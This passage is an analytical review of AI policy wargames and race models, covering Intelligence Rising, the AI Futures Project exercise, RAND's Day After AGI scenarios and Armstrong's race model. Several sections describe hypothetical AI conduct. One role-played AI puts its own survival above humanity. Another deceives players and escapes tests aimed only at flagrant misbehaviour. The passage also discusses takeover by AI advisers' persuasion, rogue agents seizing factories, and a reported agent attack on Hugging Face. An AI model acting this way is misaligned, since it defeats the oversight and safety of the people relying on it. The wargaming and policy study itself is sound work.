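The players were also an unusual group. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI risk. Of the other 38, half were for university courses, training courses or student groups, seven were for think tanks or non-profits, and four were for AI companies. Government bodies do not appear as a category. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. That makes their moves better informed, but many of them had probably heard the warnings about an AI race before playing.

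Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) overstated the findings when it reported that the project validates growing alarm about runaway competition. People who were worried about a race designed a game about a race, and many of the players shared the worry. The games are more informative where players did something that the rules left open, so each pattern is worth checking against the rules.

### Theft, treaties and last-minute attacks

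Teams tended to ally by country. The players for China and for Tencent or Baidu spent most of their turns planning together at one table, although nobody had told them to. The American government had to win over its companies, often with favours such as light regulation, and those companies went behind its back much more often than Chinese companies did with their government. This difference came partly from players' beliefs about the two countries and partly from the facilitators. When the American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators made it pass extra checks, which stood for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. They treated full nationalisation as acceptable in China. The facilitators may well be right about the politics, but China's advantage here came from their rulings rather than from what the players did.

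Cyber theft was widespread, especially by governments. Late in a game, one bloc often led in research while the other led in hacking, and a successful theft in the final round could turn a clear lead into a tie or into open conflict. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their cyber power for defence and still lost the dice roll. The rules make theft attractive because one action can gain research that took a rival years. A team can also build up cyber power in secret, while military build-ups are visible to everyone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this is one reason military build-ups seemed less destabilising than cyber ones. They add that players seemed to think hacking broke fewer norms than sending troops. Taiwan came up often, usually through a blockade that slowed American research, but it rarely decided a game.

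Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the technology jointly, and in those few somebody usually cheated. That sounds like a grim verdict on human nature, but the number of teams has a lot to do with it. If each of four teams independently had a 16 per cent chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in about half of all games:

$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^4 \approx 0.50$$

Broken treaties could therefore be common even if most players kept their word. The facilitator's secret question may also encourage cheating by giving the idea to players who might not have thought of it. Players also don't have to face voters or angry colleagues after they cheat.

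In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Some conflicts became military, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. The facilitators never saw fighting improve an ending, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to deploy in a hurry. The rules set victory conditions for each team, so a team gains little by accepting second place. The game also ends soon after someone reaches the top of the technology tree, so players don't have to fear later retaliation. Real leaders would have to live in the world after the attack, but they might reason much as the players did if they believed the winner's AI would make the outcome permanent.

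Staying out of the race did not help governments much either. When both governments left companies alone, American companies tended to get ahead and often neglected safety, which sometimes provoked a violent response from China. More often, governments reacted to problems only after they appeared. Some players were still dealing with misinformation while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or building the final system.

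The designers built much of this into the game, in which companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act first. A government also gets only two actions a round, or ten to fourteen in the whole game, so an action used on misinformation can't be used to audit AI companies. But the rules allowed players to order audits early, and they rarely made audits a priority. Sometimes a government acted firmly on safety at the start and then turned to other goals. That shift is better evidence of how players set priorities, because no rule required it.

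In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on newer research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. The study leaves out the games that used it. Comparing those games with the earlier ones could help show whether the government players had lacked ideas or had other priorities.

Companies mostly left safety work until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. As they neared the top of the technology tree, they hurried to do the missing safety research while preparing to deploy. The rules encourage this, because safety research does not bring a company closer to winning, and a rival could deploy first. A bad roll in the game also would not kill anyone. These are good reasons to be careful with the result, but it is still uncomfortable, since many of these players knew the risks well and that was evidently not enough to make them start on safety early.

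### Before the good endings

Games were most likely to end well when players recognised early how big the problem was, built trust over several game years, and eventually signed treaties with strict verification for both governments and companies. Agreements that teams drafted in the last minutes often collapsed. Each round covers two years, so a government that waits until the final round to propose inspections is too late.

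Under the rules, facilitators ask teams whether they want to defect, and they make cheating harder if the parties have put a lot of effort into verification. Because the rules build in this benefit, the game cannot show that verification works. It may show how seldom players arrange verification in time, but the players who did may also have been the ones who most wanted a deal. The study does not report how many games ended well, so it is hard to separate the effect of verification from the effect of wanting a deal.

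Even when players agreed to approach advanced AI slowly, checked each other closely and didn't cheat, the ending usually still depended on a dice roll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the roll represents the difficulty of governing AI globally and making it safe. A designer who thought either problem was easier could set better odds, and the same play would then lead to good endings more often.

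### Giving the AI a player

In Intelligence Rising, teams build AI, but in the AI Futures Project's exercise, one player acts as the AI. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until superhuman AI appears by the end of 2027. Its exercise follows a similar story, with other players in roles such as the US President, China or the head of a leading AI company. Like Intelligence Rising, the exercise is meant to teach. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a call for a developer, the group says it hopes millions of people will eventually play an online version, perhaps with AI models in the other roles.

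Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session in which he played the AI. A dozen people with experience in areas such as AI and national security took part, and one of them represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

At the start, Adler rolled dice to find out what his character valued. His AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. In another session, the AI player drew from a range of goals that included aligned, misaligned and mixed ones.

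The designers use a draw because they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. They choose the odds of misalignment, so a session in which the AI turns on people is not evidence of how likely that is, but it can show how people deal with an AI whose goals they do not know. Intelligence Rising shows little of this, because its safety roll comes at the end, when players can no longer respond to the result. In the AI Futures exercise, a misaligned AI can deceive players for hours, and they have a chance to catch it.

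Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence, and that his plans were probably worse than anything a real one would think of. This makes the exercise too easy on the humans unless the facilitator compensates by ruling that the AI's plans work better than they sound. The result then depends on the facilitator's guess about what a superintelligence could do. Another participant in an AI Futures game was frustrated that the success of people's more creative strategies depended on a facilitator's rushed decisions.

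### Two games about a pause

One participant compared two sessions of the AI Futures exercise. In the first, the American administration was unusually competent and worried about AI, and led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. The set-up resembled Plan A, a proposal for such a pause. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

In the second game, China was the competent and worried government. It wanted to avoid human extinction but also considered American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other players tried to act as their characters would in reality. The US was unwilling to stop, and the AIs won easily.

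The participant's explanation was that China has much less bargaining power than the US. As in Karnofsky's example of sharing the gains, a country that expects to win has little reason to accept an equal split. Fear of an AI takeover can change that. Suppose control of the future is worth 100, the US would win a race nine times in ten, and American leaders think the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in a takeover. Racing is then worth

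$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 45,$$

which is less than the 50 they would get from an equal share after a safe pause. For China, racing is worth 10 if there is no danger and 5 if the danger is that high, so it would accept an equal share in both cases. Whether there is a pause depends on how much the leading country fears a takeover.

China had little to offer an American government that didn't have that fear. It also had little influence over other countries. When it countered the American deal in the first game, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it, because they were afraid to oppose the US. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to catch up in computing power. Another person who knew the game thought China could still have done better by pressing for a deal earlier and more aggressively.

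The AI in the second game wanted power but kept to some ethical limits. American companies tested it mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would not have committed, so they missed the problem. The participant concluded that an AI could take over through persuasion early in such a game, before it was superhuman, because everyone with influence would need AI advisers by then. The advisers could also exploit quarrels between people. But the participant was unsure whether real AIs would be that persuasive, and in a game somebody has to decide whether the persuasion works.

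Taiwan mattered more in this game than it usually did in Intelligence Rising. At one point missiles destroyed data centres, which made each new chip from Taiwan more valuable. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month, one month's output is 3 per cent of the total. If missiles destroy 70 units, the same output is 10 per cent of the remaining 30.

The contrast between the two sessions suggests that a pause is much easier when the leading country wants one, but two games prove very little. If humans won half of all sessions whatever the set-up, a win followed by a loss would still happen a quarter of the time. A different draw of the AI's goals might also have changed either result. In the first game, the scenario gave the strongest country a government that wanted a pause, which was most of what a pause required. The sessions were held under the Chatham House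 Rule, which forbids revealing who attended, so outsiders cannot judge how well the person playing China understood China. The argument about bargaining power is better evidence than the results of the games, because anyone can check its steps without having attended.

### Animal advocates in Warsaw

The designers of Intelligence Rising tried teams other than governments and AI companies in early versions, and found that those with neither AI research of their own nor the power to regulate it could do very little. An exercise in Warsaw in September 2025 focused on one such group, the animal movement. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how 19 of the movement's leaders played an adapted version of the AI Futures exercise. They played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, funders, the media and animal advocates, over four rounds in three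 hours.

The scenario began in January 2029, with J. D. Vance's administration governing the US. China was introducing an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the players heard that American companies had built AGI.

Advocates ran huge campaigns against the system in several African regions, but the campaigns had little effect on consumers because the chicken was cheap and easy to get. Vegan employees at a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, and the strike worked briefly. Once AGI had arrived, the employees were replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. Some groups lost their charitable status after meat producers lobbied the government. A frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president.

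The strike is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, which is that people lose their leverage when employers no longer need them. The strike happened because players thought it was plausible, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

Advocates did have some successes. Thanks to contacts its funders had made early on, the movement received hundreds of millions of dollars from animal-loving employees at AI companies who had become extremely rich. A coalition of advocacy groups helped its members survive when large donors stopped funding some of them. Alternative proteins did well in most countries because governments that feared war wanted a secure food supply, so advocates did not have to persuade them to care about animals. The exception was the US, which banned cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells) in the first round and kept the ban in place, holding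 back the industry there.

The format put the advocates at a disadvantage because a public campaign can take years to change opinion, and four rounds left no time for that. The organisers also wrote a starting scenario full of rivalry between great powers. Every run ended with the US and China close to war, which Sentient Futures found notable, but all the runs used versions of an exercise about an AI race. People from the animal movement also played the presidents and company bosses, so those characters may have behaved as animal advocates imagine they would. Sentient Futures warns that the game was only as good as the players' understanding of their roles, and says that next time it would make players spend more of their moves on animals instead of the AI race.

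The day after the game, a gunman killed the American political activist Charlie Kirk. Sentient Futures cites this as a reason to take the game's wilder events more seriously. Political violence is possible, but a story with enough dramatic events will usually include one that resembles something in the news.

One participant said that the animal groups were "woefully underprepared" and doubted that anyone had worked out a proper strategy beforehand. The game's rules explain this less well than they explain the approach of war, because the organisers had assigned roles by expertise and these players knew the movement from the inside. Animal groups could prepare for some of the game's events without believing the rest of the scenario. For example, an advocacy group can decide now what it would do if a donor gave it a fortune or if it lost its charitable status, since either could happen without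 AGI.

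## What do officials lack when they rehearse an AI crisis?

One player in Warsaw doubted that the animal movement had worked out a strategy beforehand. RAND looks for a similar lack of advance planning in the US government. Its Day After AGI exercises begin after a crisis has started, and participants must decide what to tell the president. Before applying this format to AI, RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation and then attacks on computer networks, as its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes.

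Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) start with the crisis in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* because they doubt that the government can deal with the effects of AGI mainly by making policy in advance. Those effects could be very large, but nobody knows what form they will take. The researchers expect American policy to develop through incidents that force a response, and one of them, Joel Predd, had already argued for contingency plans on those grounds. If they are right, the most useful preparation is whatever would help officials in the first days of an emergency.

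The exercises cannot test this premise, because each one begins with an emergency. The EU wrote its AI Act without waiting for a disaster, so governments can make policy without a crisis. But officials will need to respond to some crises even if legislators do better than RAND expects.

### Two hours and two turns

Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Someone playing the Treasury secretary speaks for the Treasury's interests but does not have to imitate any real secretary. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

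In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on the crisis and answers questions. The players discuss their goals and options, then agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps, then review their earlier advice. In some runs, the facilitator also asks them to work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis.

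RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that anything the scenario does not mention is the same as today. Players therefore cannot solve the crisis with imaginary technology. But they also learn little about a society that AI has already transformed, because the simulated world is nearly the same as today's.

Unlike Intelligence Rising, the format has no dice and no winner. RAND writes both turns beforehand, so players do not find out whether their advice would have worked. A note-taker records the discussion under three headings. "Key issues" are the judgements on which the players' advice depended, "capabilities" are things they wished the government could do, and "playbooks" are plans they wished someone had written. Suppose a committee argues about whether to halt every driverless taxi in the country. The key issue is which taxis are dangerous, the capability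 is a way to stop only those, and the playbook is a plan for who phones which manufacturer. The note-taker can record all three even if no player names them. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It opens after a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The attackers have targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world.

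A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

The players included former deputy secretaries, serving political appointees, civil servants and military officers, from departments such as State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. But only 17 of the 50 places across the four runs went to current or former officials, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the other 33. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, while the third group of twelve had one official and nine junior analysts. Agreement between such different groups is more impressive, but Smith and colleagues do not separate the officials' requests from the analysts', so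 a reader cannot tell whether government experience made a difference.

They also emphasised loss of control because it could cause so much harm, although they say it is unclear how it might happen. The exercise is therefore more useful for showing what the players did in the first turn, when they had several suspects.

### Deciding whom to blame

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected, and China's part in the response changed completely from one suspect to the next.

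| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to block Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks around the world before the agents spread | Essential partner |

The US could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help secure the world's networks. Players in every run therefore wanted the government to get better at attribution, or working out who is behind an attack.

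A small calculation shows what attribution is worth. Suppose there are two options, to confront China or to cooperate with it, and the right choice costs nothing. Confronting an innocent China costs 100, and cooperating with a guilty one costs 40. If $p$ is the probability that China did it, confrontation has an expected cost of $100(1-p)$ and cooperation has one of $40p$. Confrontation is the better bet only when

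$$100(1-p) < 40p, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{5}{7} \approx 0.71.$$

If the evidence is evenly balanced, cooperation is better, with an expected loss of 20. If investigators can identify the attacker for certain within a week, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay causes a loss of less than 20. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the value of attribution depends on how much damage a country suffers while it waits.

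Players in every run feared further attacks. They said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards aggressive action, even if that action was disruptive. This fear makes waiting seem riskier. Defences that work against any attacker reduce that risk, and the players identified several: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

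Smith and colleagues report that players considered these no-regret options. That seems right for better defences and for plans, which cost little until someone uses them. Cutting off a data centre is a more doubtful case, because a hospital that relies on it loses access to its records whoever the attacker was. The players seem to have sensed this, since they also asked for estimates of the social and economic damage their emergency measures would do.

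A real attack in July 2026 gives some idea of how long attribution can take. OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's coverage, both from August 2026. RAND's players get their answer after about a week, so the scenario's timing looks reasonable. But OpenAI was identifying its own agents. A government investigating from outside might need longer, especially if the agents' owner had a reason to stay silent.

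### What the players asked for

In every run, players wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but didn't know how to do it, which systems were most at risk, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard sectors as a list of infrastructure to protect, but these were too broad to use for deciding what to unplug first. The government would also need cooperation from the companies, many of them foreign, that make and run the machines. Some players suggested building a physical off switch into each machine, because an attacker who controls the software could ignore a remote command. Others worried about the risks to security and civil rights of letting the government switch off so many products.

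Players also wanted people who could quickly examine an unfamiliar AI model, work out where it came from and tell whether an attack was deliberate. Most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might have to borrow them. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, likewise recommend giving the government more AI expertise and making infrastructure more resilient. They also work at RAND, so their support isn't fully independent.

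Once the players knew they faced a rogue AI, they wanted to attack it. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. Players in all four runs wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. One group realised the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks, which the government would need to organise everything else.

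Officials can also lack reliable data. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise from the Washington think tank CSIS, an AI agent plays China. The agent first disrupted the contractors that move military supplies, then switched to corrupting the data in the software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo. Secure telephones would not solve this problem, because the figures would already be false before anyone sent them.

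Some of the players' requests conflict. At least some players in each run thought that only AI could defend against AI-enabled attacks and wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the crisis, but isolating data centres could stop that research. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither could agree on whether citizens should destroy suspicious machines. Some players saw this as civil defence, while others thought people would smash equipment that the country needed.

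A back channel to the Chinese government for discussing rogue AI looks like the easiest request to meet. All four groups wanted officials to have one and to start using it before a crisis, so that each side would know how the other saw the threat. It would be most valuable in the week when officials in Washington did not yet know whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner. The players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos, and a channel might help with that too.

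The players' long list is unsurprising, since they did not have to pay for anything on it. Plans are also easy to ask for. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026), a wargame about attacks on American infrastructure during a war with China, did not involve rogue AI but also revealed missing playbooks and uncertainty about who should act. Such requests may show that American emergency planning is weak in general. The needs more specific to an AI crisis are people who can examine an AI model quickly and a way to stop machines that nobody controls any longer.

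### When the attacker is not the main mystery

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence learns that China plans to spend \$200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that, over six runs, the players had to judge whether either claim was true. The players wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself.

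They also disagreed about what the claims would mean if true. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to bypass normal government procedure and take steps that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. The AI Futures Project's pause games showed a similar division between governments, but here the division was within a single American committee. Better intelligence about China's programme would not settle the disagreement, because some of it was about which danger mattered more.

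In Cyber Surprise, participants are unsure what a rival can do and who is behind an attack. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter account of RAND's report on six sessions, describes a Chinese AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs software weaknesses. American spies have long used such weaknesses to enter Chinese networks, and they begin to lose access. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telephone companies, as well as Taiwan, which is preparing for a major typhoon. The evidence suggests that China is responsible but doesn't prove it. China's AI might have escaped control, or someone else might be taking advantage of the confusion.

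Many players still wanted to escalate. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using their remaining access before it vanished, and some raised the possibility of stealing the system. This complicates the finding from Robot Insurgency, because people who say they need attribution before they act may not wait for it if waiting could mean losing the opportunity. However, the players knew who owned LING MAO, so they could favour sabotage without knowing who had launched the attacks. As in Intelligence Rising, they also faced no real retaliation.

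In the Viral Uplift scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, and it causes a pandemic. Governments and other groups then race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. Players disagreed about whether AI makes biological attacks somewhat easier or changes the threat entirely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. According to ThinkTankWeekly's short outside summary of the report (2026), the exercises suggested that containing the capability was probably infeasible. Players therefore consistently preferred resilience, such as medical countermeasures and better detection.

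The participants' highest priority was biological surveillance with early warning. Unlike restrictions on AI, it is useful whether a virus comes from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal. But early detection cannot stop the initial release, so choosing resilience over containment means accepting that some people will fall ill. Those illnesses are unavoidable if containment is infeasible, but giving up on it could be a serious mistake if it is only difficult. Two hours of discussion cannot establish which is true.

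Attribution is even harder in Societal Warfare, a scenario in which China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about AI taking their jobs, and the campaign later escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. Many protesters would have real grievances, which would remain even if officials proved that China had encouraged them. Players noticed that the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. State and local officials might face the crisis first, without a clear way to communicate with the federal government.

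### When the crisis is unemployment

The Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society scenarios concern damage that may not come from an attacker. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* combines 26 of these games, whose players came from government, business and civil society in the US, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of work faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond.

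They also saw that revenue from wage taxes would fall just as more people needed help. Suppose 100 workers each pay 20 in tax, which gives the government 2,000. If 20 of them lose their jobs and each needs 25 in support, revenue falls to 1,600 and spending rises by 500. That leaves the government 900 worse off, or 45 per cent of its original revenue, even if the companies that replaced the workers make record profits.

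Players feared that these companies could grow powerful enough to resist governments, a concern similar to that of Kulveit and colleagues. The players also found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI quickly could cause unrest at home and adopting it slowly could mean falling behind.

RAND's recommendations include monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, to begin once job losses pass a set threshold. Legislators would have to choose that threshold before they knew what AI unemployment would look like. If they set it too high, help would arrive late, and if they set it too low, an ordinary recession could trigger it. RAND also suggests trying out shorter working weeks and a basic income before a crisis, when there is still time to learn from a failed trial.

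### Cabinets in Europe

The best evidence about serving officials comes from exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran for senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis in which criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes the model.

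This gave the officials a conflict of interest that RAND's American players mostly avoided. If the officials acted against the company, they would damage a strategic asset and admit that they had supervised it badly. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on what the company told them. One remedy would be for governments to make disclosure a condition of public funding and contracts, because they have the most leverage before they hand over the money.

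In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Pressure on FlowGPT's maker then achieves very little, because criminals can use the other model. Officials are left with measures such as protecting likely targets, but none of the three countries' agencies had a baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so the players could not decide what to protect first.

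They also lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, so they wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. For example, a rule might require the cabinet to meet if cyberattacks close three hospitals for more than a day. Having a threshold matters more than the exact number, since ministers who have backed the company responsible have a reason to keep calling the problem routine.

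In Canada, CIGI and the Privy Council Office also spent a full day in spring 2025 working through AI security scenarios with people from government, universities and business.

### Hundreds of games

By autumn 2025, RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. RAND has published accounts of far fewer, at most 102. Its reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise, Viral Uplift and Societal Warfare cover 33 runs in total, and the economic report covers 26. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on another 26, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* on 17. The true total is probably lower than 102 because some games seem to be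 counted in more than one report. For instance, both the economic report and the one on loss of control include Business and Civil Society games from overlapping periods.

The published reports mostly describe themes that came up repeatedly, and seldom give the number of players who disagreed. For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, then had people review the result. A summary of common themes can easily leave out an idea that only one group had.

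As a more demanding test, Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with players who can attribute the attack quickly, or with infrastructure that is already better protected. In Bartels's terms, this would turn an exploration into an alternative conditions game. If players who learn the attacker's identity on the first day still give much the same advice as those who wait a week, faster attribution is less useful than the original players believed.

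## What do mathematical models say about speed, safety and growth?

To rerun Robot Insurgency with one condition changed, RAND needs another two hours and another dozen busy people. A researcher with a mathematical model can change one number and get the new result in seconds. She also has to write down every assumption, so anyone who disagrees with the result can look for the assumption behind it. But the countries and firms in a model can only do what its equations allow, so none of them will steal a rival's research unless the modeller thought to include theft.

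Some of these models cover the race to build advanced AI and how much safety rivals give up to win it. Others cover how AI could affect growth and wages, and how much danger the benefits would be worth.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and $m$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

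Lowering safety by 0.1 therefore helps a team as much as adding 0.1 of capability. If $m$ is 10, capability usually decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety. If $m$ is 0.1, the team with the lowest safety level will nearly always win.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 0$ the teams do not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

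Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. If all teams choose the same safety level $s$, each wins with probability $1/n$. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$.

The team gains because it overtakes the best of its rivals if its capability had left it less than $\varepsilon$ behind. Its capability could be anywhere in a range of width $m$, so this happens with probability $\varepsilon/m$, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth $s$, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth $s(1-e)$, so overtaking gains the team $se$. It also loses something, because it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work by $\varepsilon$. The gain and loss balance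 when

$$\frac{\varepsilon s e}{m} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \quad \text{which means} \quad s = \frac{m}{ne}.$$

Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams choose complete safety whenever $m$ is at least $ne$.

With $m = 1$ and enmity $e = 1$, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, giving a 50 per cent chance of disaster, while five teams each choose one fifth, giving an 80 per cent chance. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. Halving the enmity has the same effect on safety as halving the number of teams. At $e = 0.5$, two teams take no risk, and five teams face a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging projects and building trust between rivals.

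### Why knowing more can be worse

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', it chooses

$$s = \frac{c}{ne - e + 1},$$

again capped at 1. Weak teams therefore take more risks than strong ones. With two teams and full enmity, a team with capability 0.8 chooses safety of 0.4, and one with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the leader and the runner-up matter. If the runner-up trails by $\Delta$ and the leader's safety level is $s$, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below $s - \Delta$, so winning is worth at most $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. The runner-up stops trying to win once the leader's safety level falls to $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses that level. With full enmity ($e = 1$), a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent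 risk of disaster.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster at full enmity:

| Teams | Range of capability ($m$) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams know no one's capability, including their own. This remains true at lower enmity, but the order of the other two columns can reverse. With two teams, $m = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk is 56 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent if they know everyone's. Adding teams can also reduce the risk in one special case, when teams know only their own capability. The danger then comes from races in which even the winner is weak, and a weak winner is less likely with more teams.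 At $m = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five.

The result about information concerns knowledge of teams' capabilities, and the model contains no agreement to verify, so the result does not necessarily count against the inspections called for elsewhere in the AI debate. However, an inspector checking compliance with an agreement might also learn how capable a team is. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

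They justified the case of complete ignorance by arguing that, in 2013, research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is harder to defend now that companies publish test scores and study one another's models closely. The model also makes a disaster equally bad for every firm, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, and it does not let teams invest in becoming more capable. Nobody has measured $m$ or $e$, so the 50 per cent figure is not a forecast. The direction of each effect is more useful, but even that depends on the assumption that teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds.

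### Sharing safety research

If safety precautions slow a team down, the leading team could give its rivals better precautions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) built a model suited to studying such strategies. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the model combines the dilemma in nuclear strategy between projecting power and avoiding catastrophe with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race.

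Rivals may respond to shared safety research by taking more risks. In a slight extension of Armstrong's model, the effect of sharing depends on what the leader shares. Two teams with $m = 1$ and $e = 1$ choose a safety level of one half. If the leader publishes a technique that halves the time each precaution takes, a team's score becomes $c - s/2$. Skimping on safety then raises a team's score by only half as much, so the equilibrium safety level doubles to 1 and the risk disappears.

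Now suppose the technique instead works automatically and prevents a fifth of disasters whatever else a team does. A team's AI then works with probability $0.2 + 0.8s$. Each bit of skimping adds only 0.8 times as much danger as before, so teams skimp more. In equilibrium the AI works with probability

$$0.8 \times \frac{m}{ne} = 0.4,$$

and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 60 per cent. In this example, the technique would have to prevent more than half of all disasters by itself before sharing it made the world safer. Real teams are unlikely to adjust so precisely, but the example is a reason to share methods that make caution quicker before methods that make carelessness less dangerous.

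### When a rule would help

*To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) models when firms develop AI unsafely and when that does harm. To win the prize, a firm must complete a certain number of development steps. Safe firms pay for precautions and move at normal speed, while unsafe firms skip them and move faster, but risk a disaster that hurts only themselves. The more steps the race needs, the more the ordinary costs and income along the way matter relative to the prize.

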